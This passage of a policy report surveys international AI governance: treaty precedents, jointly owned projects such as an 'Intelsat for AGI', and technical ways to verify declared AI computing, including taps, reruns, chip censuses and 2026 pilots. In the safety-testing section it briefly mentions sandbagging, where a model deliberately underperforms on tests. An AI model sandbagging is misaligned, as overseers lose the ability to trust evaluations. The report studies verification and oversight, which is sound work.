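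The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with non-members in certain chemicals. American chemical companies urged the Senate to ratify the treaty because they feared losing export sales. A similar rule for AI could bar members from selling advanced chips, chipmaking machines or cloud computing to countries outside the agreement. Such a rule would be powerful because there are few suppliers. But the United States already denies China many of its best chips, so the threat to withhold them has lost much of its force. A promise to restore sales might do more to persuade China to join, though the sales would also strengthen the country Americans fear most.

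The comparison is weakest on the cost of giving up the banned product. Chemical companies developed, and could sell, substitutes for CFCs that did the same job at a modest extra cost. A developer that gives up frontier training has nothing equivalent to sell. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, and treaty members had to add limits on HFCs in 2016.

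The protocol's most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018, American government scientists reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019, scientists used air measurements from islands in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because too few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

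Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. Emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes below their 2014–2018 average, and those from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. Other treaty members imposed no sanctions. Nothing indicates that the government in Beijing had ordered the violation, so it could end the violation without giving up a policy of its own.

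Scientists detected the violation without entering any factories because CFC-11 spreads through air that anyone can sample. An AI training run releases no substance that outsiders could detect this way. Discovering the emissions also took six years, which was tolerable only because the ozone layer changes over decades.

### What statistics can add

Four treaties can't establish a general rule. The Montreal Protocol had trade measures, a fund, cheap substitutes and a gas that anyone could measure, so its success doesn't show which of these was necessary. The naval treaty failed after both its loopholes and Japan's politics had weakened it. Choosing four other treaties could easily lead to different lessons.

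Larger collections of treaties mostly describe what the treaties require. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate are subject to no oversight. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, with the most weight on the number of verification methods and how much inspectors may see. The table lists some of these scores alongside what later happened to each agreement.

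| Agreement | Verification score | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| START I (strategic missiles) | 58.69 | Ran its full term, to 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Inspections stopped after nine years; expired in 2026 |
| INF (intermediate-range missiles) | 53.74 | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | The United States left in 2018 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | The Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale |
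| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force since 1961, with no major military breach known |

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Antarctic Treaty have nearly the same score but opposite compliance records. Inspection could still be useful, because negotiators write strict rules where they expect cheating, and the Antarctic Treaty was easy to keep because few governments have wanted a military base there. Wan and colleagues found that treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. They attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the means to demand strict rules from the other. For AI, they expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by set events to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data.

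A statistical study of compliance would also be limited to the violations that somebody has discovered. In 1988, a researcher would have had little evidence of Soviet biological weapons violations beyond a disputed anthrax outbreak.

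## Joint ownership, from satellites and uranium to AI projects

The 1946 plan to put the world's dangerous nuclear plants under one international owner never took effect, but governments have since jointly owned other strategic technologies. The histories of the satellite organisation Intelsat and the uranium companies Urenco and Eurodif show under what conditions the partners kept their promises to one another.

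### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

In the early 1960s, the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a worldwide network alone. In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, Congress chose instead to build one with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and goodwill in developing countries, whereas the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network mainly for rich countries. The United States also needed other countries' consent anyway, because the network required ground stations on their soil.

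The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in August 1964 to set up a shared communications satellite system. Each member's share depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its long-distance telephone traffic. The share determined how much capital the member paid in and how many votes it had. COMSAT, a private American company, managed the system and bought satellites from other firms.

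Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%. Later members could receive at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. (These figures are consistent only if the initial share was closer to 61%.) The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. On some matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

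European governments had considered building a rival system but found that their technology wasn't good enough. Intelsat offered them satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to its inventions. They also obtained a promise that the members would negotiate permanent terms later, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk.

The United States kept that promise. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system, and COMSAT gave up management by 1979. By then Intelsat had served every continent for a decade. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business, and the end of the Cold War reduced American interest in it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

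The United States gave up its majority when that majority was already losing value, because other countries were learning to build satellites. The leading country in an AI project may instead expect its advantage to grow, and Forethought acknowledges that this could make the United States less willing to accept similar terms.

### Uranium plants with several owners

The three governments behind Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, have more equal power than Intelsat's members had. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and the partnership has lasted more than 50 years. Each government can veto sharing the company's technology with another country, because a committee of the three must approve it unanimously. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities own the rest. The company has plants in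 all three countries, so no government could seize the whole business by taking over the plant on its own soil.

The veto did not prevent theft. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started working for a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. He translated technical documents, copied centrifuge designs and took the copies to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan used the technology to enrich uranium for the bombs it tested in 1998, and Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The old centrifuges that the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to use were derived from a design he stole.

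Eurodif gave its foreign partners a share of the output but left the plant in France, under French control. Iran acquired a 10% stake in 1975, lent about $1 billion for construction and received the right to buy a tenth of the enriched uranium. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled the purchases and stopped paying, but later asked for uranium. France delivered none, and Iran's stake gave it no means of getting the uranium. The two countries argued over the money until a 1991 settlement, under which France repaid about $1.6 billion. Although Iran had also broken its side of the contract, its officials still cite Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

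CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, is a more popular model for a joint AI project but a less useful test of shared control. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A member that left with all of CERN's knowledge would gain little power over the others.

### Who could outvote whom in an "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts the satellite model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build artificial general intelligence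 (AGI).

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%, an average of less than 2% each. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from frontier training. Later members and private investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

| Decision | What it needs to pass | Who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | More than half of the votes | The United States |
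| Major | Two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | The United States, any four founders, or any group with more than a third of the votes |

The United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions include the choice of developer, the values the AI should follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. To pass one of these, the United States would need about another 14.7% of the votes, and the other eight founders together would have just enough. If one average-sized ally refused, it would need votes from outside the founding group. The United States could also block any major decision, since everyone else together would have at most 48%.

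These calculations assume that shares without votes still count towards the total. If they don't, and private investors buy at least 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, the United States alone would hold two thirds of the remaining votes. The only restraint on it would then be the requirement for six founders, which MacAskill's draft treaty omits. The draft also makes enforcement a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty for its own violations.

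Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends giving other countries a say in only a few decisions. This would make the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy, while preserving most of the benefits of an international project. But the draft's list of major decisions doesn't mention the size of training runs or the use of a model inside the project before deployment. A two-thirds vote would set the project's general safety policy, but that policy would have to cover internal use explicitly. Otherwise, the United States could use a new model for AI research before its partners had any right to object.

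### What would stop the host from seizing the project

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. MacAskill wants to give every founder access to a kill switch for the data centres, and to divide the encrypted weights among the founders so that nobody can use them unless two thirds consent. Whether these safeguards would work is partly an engineering question. Without them, the partners would have to rely on law and on what they could withhold.

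Withholding supplies would work slowly. The Netherlands could stop exporting lithography machines, and Japan and South Korea could hold back other parts of the supply chain, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running for years. The threat is strongest before the project has all the chips it needs. Partners could improve their position by delivering chips in stages and keeping a large share of them in their own countries.

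The closest precedent supports the sceptics. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) recounts how Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 to develop atomic energy together and to continue after the war unless both governments decided to stop. Once the bomb worked, the United States ended the collaboration through the McMahon Act of 1946. Britain had to repeat much of the work at great expense and tested its own bomb in 1952.

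The wartime agreements were secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them when it passed the act. A public treaty ratified by the Senate would be harder to abandon. But Bostrom points out that a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, so foreign partners would have no remedy in those courts.

The timing of renegotiation also favours the host. MacAskill's draft treaty, like the 1964 Intelsat agreement, is an interim arrangement. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. The Americans could therefore use the new system for up to five years before renegotiating, and by then their partners' bargaining power might have disappeared. Renegotiating before the decisive training run would protect partners better, but would also make American support harder to win.

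### A US-led partnership, a middle-power project and a global monopoly

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. He thinks the United States would probably make the decisions after informing or consulting the others. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay towards development and receive contracts and aircraft, with access that depends on their contribution. Allies would be protected by "voice" (they could object) and "exit" (they could leave). An ally that leaves before the training run takes its money and supplies with it, but it takes away much less if it leaves afterwards.

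Belfield ranks this partnership above purely private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, restraint towards rivals and resistance to misuse. He puts it second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. His most useful argument is that one leader might secretly order a surprise attack, but persuading several governments and companies to join one would be much harder. The project would also have to tell its members when a large training run was due and how much compute it would use. It could share some of that information with China as reassurance.

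Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that would avoid American control altogether. It would have a few central sites, and members would contribute money, chips, data or staff. Appointed managers would make most decisions under the governments' supervision, but Abecassis and colleagues don't say how votes would be divided. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of them already have well-paid jobs in America, so the number is better evidence of the possible talent pool than of who would move.

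Computing power is a bigger obstacle. Five planned European centres are each supposed to have at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. If each chip is as fast as Google's TPUv7, 500,000 of them would equal about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. The partnership also could not use all that capacity for one project. Abecassis and colleagues hope to compensate with better algorithms and a focus on reliability, and they argue that the partnership would be valuable even if it stayed behind the frontier.

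The partnership would also depend on the United States for chips, so Washington could slow it by restricting exports. Members have some leverage, such as the Dutch lithography machines. Belfield thinks the threat of a separate allied project could help persuade the Americans to share control, but he doubts that countries such as Japan and South Korea would carry it out, because they rely on the United States for defence.

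The most ambitious proposal would leave only one advanced AI project in the world. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes banning all training runs above a compute threshold, except those in a single, highly secure facility in a neutral country such as Singapore. It suggests a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used in the largest known run today. The facility would try to make models with existing abilities provably safe before building stronger ones. *Taking control* (2023) includes the same institution in a wider set of policies to prevent human extinction.

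A small host such as Singapore would find it harder than the United States to use a seized AI system against the rest of the world. But concentrating everything at one site would give a larger power a single target. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. This would reduce the danger but make secrecy harder. Their proposal would let many countries join the ban and share the benefits while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. Members excluded from that research would be in a position like Iran's in Eurodif, entitled to the output but dependent on others to deliver it.

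MAGIC's founders would have to secure a pause before they could start, because the monopoly exists only if other countries actually stop. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree, but they imagine that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty.

### The case against a joint project

Critics expect a committee of governments to be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and extra costs, as Belfield himself notes. Vetoes can also hold up routine business. In the late 1970s, Dutch politicians delayed a Urenco contract with Brazil because they wanted stricter controls on the plutonium that Brazil might extract from the fuel. Intelsat moved quickly, reaching worldwide coverage five years after its founding, but one member could make most of the decisions. A joint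 project probably can't have both that speed and an equal say for all its members.

Delay may also be desirable if the next step is dangerous. MacAskill wants the project to have a large enough lead to slow down at critical moments. To build that lead, it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The project would therefore begin by accelerating AI, and partners and rivals would have to believe the United States' promise to slow down later, just when the system was becoming most useful.

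Shared projects also risk leaks, and Khan's theft shows how much damage one subcontractor's employee can do. More partners mean more people to check, but a national project can leak too. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen, but several of the other spies were American. Belfield would reduce the risk by placing all the main computing clusters in the United States under the protection of its security agencies, but that would make it easier for the host to take over. Spreading the machines and weights among the partners would make a takeover harder but give thieves more places to try.

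Even a well-guarded project with honest members might hold too much power. A monopoly on AGI would leave everyone else dependent on a few officials and contractors, without competing companies to expose its failures or offer customers an alternative. MacAskill lists this among his main hesitations, but replies that the alternative may be AGI under one government, and that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship because each member will insist on safeguards against the others. This reply is convincing as long as the members can still refuse. Under his voting rule, four founders would have to oppose the United States together, and several of them depend on it for protection. The safeguards would be stronger if courts, legislatures and outside inspectors could also stop the project.

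The exclusion of China may be the hardest objection to answer. Belfield considers a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, and would put off agreements with rivals until the allied project is well established. MacAskill would invite China to buy shares, and would not make Taiwan a founder, to make it easier for China to join. But China would have to stop its own frontier training in return, and even if it bought all 23% on offer, it could not block a major decision by itself.

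China could also stay outside and refrain from frontier training in return for a share of the profits, limited access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it kept training, members would cut it off from AI-related trade. China would have to trust the sovereignty promise when the coalition had AGI and it did not, which is the kind of shift in power that Fearon's model describes. An allied project could therefore make its members safer from one another but give China more reason to race or to sabotage it. An arrangement that limited both sides would address that danger more directly.

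### Open shareholding as an alternative

Bostrom would leave AGI to companies and let governments, funds and individuals around the world buy shares. He describes this as close to the present system. A company might sell some shares with many votes and others with few, and might limit any one country to 20%. Governments would still regulate safety. Private investors would provide most of the money, and work could proceed without waiting for a treaty.

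Bostrom argues that property rights would make the arrangement credible. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. Rich and influential Americans would own shares too, so they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Bostrom thinks this may protect foreigners better than a treaty that Congress can override.

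The US Constitution protects the value of the shares better than it protects influence over AI. If Washington took over the company and paid a fair price, a foreign government would be compensated for its shares but lose its vote. The US government can also freeze foreigners' assets in a national emergency, as Bostrom acknowledges. Even without a seizure, it could ban the company from selling its best systems abroad, and foreign shareholders with a minority stake could not overrule it.

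Open shareholding also rewards people who already own AI companies. One commenter on the paper objected that founders and early investors would receive a fortune for work that the commenter believed had put everyone at risk. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains without confiscating the shares.

Investors who own part of every leading company might have less interest in seeing one of them win at any cost. They would still profit from faster development, and buying shares doesn't oblige anyone to stop a training run. Bostrom expects that China might continue its own programme even if it owned a large stake in American companies and trusted Washington to respect its ownership, because the United States could still restrict exports of the resulting AI.

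## Technical tests of checking declared computing

A foreign government that owns shares in an AI company can't see what the company's data centres are computing. Engineers have designed ways to check whether a known data centre's computing matches what its owner declared, without exposing the owner's secrets. Nobody has built a complete system, and the first pilots, in 2026, each use no more than about a rack of chips.

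### A sealed record and a random rerun

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out a design that could go into existing data centres. Cankaya works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, and offers the design as a working draft for others to criticise. He assumes that B's government and companies may be cheating together and that A's inspectors may be trying to steal B's models.

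1. B encloses a group of servers so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables.
2. On each cable, a glass splitter sends a copy of the light to a sensor called a network tap. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the data. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. A receives only the hashes.
3. B keeps the data, along with a manifest that lists which job each stretch of hashes belongs to. B can't rewrite the data later, because it would no longer match the hashes that A holds.
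4. At any later time, A picks hashes at random, and B has to bring the matching data to a sealed room at its own site.
5. Computers in the room rerun the job from the recorded inputs and compare the result with the recorded output. Only a verdict leaves the room.

If B can't produce the data, it has failed the check.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The sealed room contains at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, and their results must match before any verdict goes out. The tap is A's device inside B's building, so B receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a tap that works this way. Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as the glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

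This design works better for serving users than for training. If a few hundred chips can hold the whole model, only requests, answers and files cross the boundary around them. A training run may spread across an entire data centre, so either the boundary has to enclose all of those chips or taps have to go on the internal links, which carry far more data. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost, and taps on the internal links about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $4 billion data centre, that is less than $400,000 at the edge or $8 million to $60 million inside. Some short internal links use copper instead of glass fibre, and taps for those would take at least a year to develop.

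### How many reruns are enough

Suppose a share f of B's recorded work is false, for example because B has described training steps as answers to customers. If A reruns n pieces of work chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is false is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Pieces rerun | Chance of a hit if 1% of the work is false | Chance of a hit if 0.1% is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
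| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

As with the random check of a chip list, the required sample depends on how small a violation A wants to find, not on the size of the data centre. If 12 million H100s, roughly the American total, ran at 40% of their peak for a month, a hidden training run the size of Grok 4's would be about 4% of their computation. A would need about 75 reruns for a 95% chance of sampling part of it, or about 900 if the hidden run were spread over a year. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP as the threshold for a global ban. A would need nearly 38,000 reruns to find a run of that size carried out within a month.

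These numbers hold only if B commits to its record before it knows which pieces A will pick. The pieces must also be similar in size, or A must give larger ones a greater chance of selection. A rerun must also expose a false piece every time. If it did so only half the time, 300 reruns would have a 78% chance of detecting a 1% share of false work, instead of 95%.

Cankaya's proposal doesn't require every check to succeed, because a government that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to avoid detection every time. Because the hashes are permanent, inspectors could also recheck old records with better software. The risk of later discovery might deter a government that worries about its reputation, but the discovery could come too late to stop a breakout.

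### Why honest reruns can disagree

The sampling arithmetic also assumes that truthfully declared work always passes, which is hard to guarantee on AI chips. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

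An AI chip divides long sums among many small units. The order in which it adds the numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many users' requests it is processing together, and a different order can change how the result is rounded. A language model chooses each next word by comparing scores. When two words are almost tied, a rounding difference can change the choice, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

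If inspectors require an exact match, honest operators will sometimes fail. Even if only one rerun in 1,000 gives a false alarm, an honest data centre has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 reruns and a 63% chance in 1,000. If inspectors accept near matches, a dishonest operator can use the tolerance to hide a slightly altered model, secret messages in the output, or other things. The computers in the sealed room may also disagree with each other, in which case the test gives no verdict.

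Cankaya's solution is to record everything that affects the rounding: the chip type, the software, the exact weights, how the model is divided among the chips and how many requests are in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model serves users. He has reproduced the arithmetic exactly for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but he hasn't yet made his program efficient. Another method, DiFR, allows for differences between reruns and tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced the output.

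Even a good method will leave some failures unexplained, and a failed match looks the same whether a faulty chip or cheating caused it. Cankaya therefore wants both governments to agree in advance on a series of investigations that reveal a little more at each stage. He treats the details as a political question and does not specify them.

Cryptographers are working on a way to replace the sealed room. With a zero-knowledge proof, B would prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it had done a calculation correctly. One system that Cankaya cites, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single older chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of words). At that speed, 300 such proofs would take 67 hours, which is already practical. But frontier models are probably much larger, and current proofs don't reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

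### Work that never enters the record

A random sample of declared jobs can't reveal a job that the party being checked never recorded. Network taps help because every bit that crosses the monitored boundary must be explained, but chips could do secret work for a while without sending anything out.

Inspectors can add up the hours of chip time that the declared jobs should have needed and compare the sum with the total available. If too few hours are left over for a violation, inspectors don't need to know how the chips were used in that time. Power meters give a separate estimate of how hard the chips worked.

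Power readings are much less useful for telling training from inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, expect this to be difficult when a well-equipped government is trying to mislead inspectors. They are more hopeful about limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text to users but not the huge volume of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code. The method would be less effective if developers found ways to train with much less communication, and they are already making progress on that.

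Chips could also supply evidence through on-chip attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about which software and model it has loaded. Some Nvidia chips already have a version of this, developed to protect cloud customers. But anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements, and a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American design made in Taiwan. Inspecting the chip wouldn't settle whether it can be trusted, because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear scientists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both rivals could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

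All of these instruments need people to check that no cable bypasses the taps, that nobody has swapped a sensor and that the declared chips are still in the building. B's government can also practise defeating the instruments on copies of the equipment before it tries to do so at a monitored site.

### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine these methods into six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not gone through formal peer review. They interviewed 18 experts and considered rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

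| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Record or certify what each chip does | One side may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Check that the declared jobs add up to all the work done | Needs new sensors and separate trusted computers |
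| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for contradictions | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spy on people, computers and communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They call the six layers largely independent, which would make them stronger in combination. If three layers each caught half of all violations and their failures were unrelated, only one violation in eight would escape all three. But some failures would be related. Taps and power meters both depend on guarding the same building and on trusted computers to analyse the results. Whistleblowers and interviewees are the same employees, so a government that can frighten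 them into silence weakens both layers. Spying on the project from outside is probably the most independent of the six.

The layers also differ in how soon they could work. Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would perform. Baker and colleagues think determined governments could get around the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

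### What is ready now and what needs years

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras. They judged that the vast majority of other methods would need years of research. One exception was a secure processor added to existing chips, similar to the device that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

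Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from a group at Oxford, rate whole agreements instead of single methods.

| Agreement | Could governments verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
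| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

By this assessment, partners in a joint project can already check that nobody is misusing what they contributed, because the institution gives them the information. A cap or pause would have to wait until the data centres have special monitoring hardware and both sides have verified a separate data centre that can analyse secret data without revealing it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers of this kind "a tall order".

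The two reports differ mostly in their assumptions about how much access governments will allow. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and argue that human inspectors with enough access can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same AI and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses, so they want methods that reveal little to foreigners. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that the second assumption is safer for rivals. Still, a pause that began next year would have to rely mainly on human inspectors, because the technology isn't ready.

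The agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford and RAND reports. All three base their estimates on literature and expert opinion, since there were no large tests to draw on.

### The pilots of 2026

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing frontier AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot of the rerun method, using network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its article describes the pilot as under way and gives no results.

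A related problem is how to prove that a computer's memory contains nothing undeclared. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports tests in which the inspector sends a short random number, and the owner's machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill the whole memory. The inspector then asks for the values at random locations. The deadline is too short for the machine to recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere, so it can answer in time only if it has stored them, which leaves no room for anything else.

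The method worked on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory. From tests on H200 hardware, Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well would bring the total to about 24 hours. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged only about 160 over a full wipe. A daily check that included the disks would therefore leave no time for other work unless Amodo found a faster way to handle them or kept them outside the monitored machines. Amodo corrected its first published figures because the calculation had left out part of the security requirement.

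Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a different test design that relies more on attestation. Lucid, a start-up, is setting up two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The test covers claims about where the chips are, what jobs they are doing and which model they have loaded. A small controller checks each server's basic software before the server starts, and signs the power readings. The chips attest to which model is loaded, and a special network card limits and measures traffic without storing it. Another computer compares this evidence with the declared jobs and issues a signed receipt.

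The institute's security team will spend 18 months attacking the system, choosing the attacks itself and not showing Lucid the plan first. The two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid has set targets in advance. The system must detect if someone moves the chips or sends too much data, and its estimate of computing from power use must be accurate to within 10%.

A 10% error in the power estimate would be acceptable in an experiment but too large for a treaty. Across the whole American stock, it would allow an undetected training run of Grok 4's size every 12 days if the owners could use the full margin everywhere. The power estimate would therefore need to be combined with the taps and reruns.

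Lucid's announcement contains no test results yet. Lucid acknowledges that sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster uses, that nobody has worked out how to install and guard such devices on 100,000 chips, and that the system can't detect undeclared chips elsewhere. Lucid also summarises Amodo's review of the field, which found good progress on the basic algorithms but rated the security of the rerun computers, the installation of taps and physical security "not on track". Attack tests of the rerun method had not started. That is the largest gap in the evidence, because a system that works when everybody cooperates may still fail against a government trying to beat it.

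### Safety and discoveries

Rerunning a job can establish how much computing it took, whether it was training or inference, and whether the model was on an approved list. But whether customers used an approved model for something forbidden, such as planning a cyberattack, is a matter of judgement. Cankaya suggests that an AI inspector in the sealed room could read the records and give a very short verdict. The inspector would have to resist text written to mislead it.

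Inspectors can verify much less about whether a model is safe. They could match the weights to confirm that the model B submits for testing is the one it uses. But as Scher and Thiergart point out, the science of testing AI is still at an early stage, so the right model may pass a test that misses its dangerous abilities. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, as an open problem. Baker and colleagues add that even perfect proof of compliance with a technical limit would not show that the limit reduces the danger.

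B's research discoveries may be the hardest thing to check. A rerun shows which code ran and what it produced, but not what the researchers learned. Experiments too small for any of these systems to cover might yield a method that halves the cost of training, and its description could fit on a page. Interviews might reveal such a discovery, but then the inspectors would know it too, and B would have given its rival the advantage it was trying to protect.

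## Evidence on hidden chips and undeclared data centres

Taps, reruns and power meters work only in buildings that inspectors know about. A government planning to break a pause could keep a second stock of chips elsewhere. The other parties would then have to notice that chips were missing or that a site was unexplained.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

A chip census would resemble the IAEA's accounts for uranium, and it would start at the factories because there are so few of them.

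1. Chip factories hand over their production records. The memory makers' records provide a cross-check, because each type of AI chip needs a fixed number of memory units.
2. Sellers list each chip's serial number and first buyer, and buyers report any resale.
3. Owners declare where their chips are. Inspectors visit and compare serial numbers with the list, checking every chip or a random sample.
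4. An owner who writes off a broken chip has to produce it, so that nobody can report a working chip as scrap.

Suppose factories have made 20 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors find 18.5 million at declared sites, owners have documented 0.9 million as scrap, and 0.3 million are in transit or in warehouses. The remaining 0.3 million may be in a secret data centre, or the gap may be due to poor bookkeeping.

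*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that a census of chips would be fairly easy. Most chips are in enormous data centres, and the post proposes tracing the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty, predicts that governments would locate large data centres within days or weeks, but says it would be harder to give each side good reason to believe that the other has no secret project. For instance, American records don't cover the chips that Huawei makes through its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

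Today's public chip counts are too rough to detect the gap in the example. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That error is more than three times the gap. Governments with access to company books should do better, but they would have to get the error well below 1%.

### What smuggling shows about today's records

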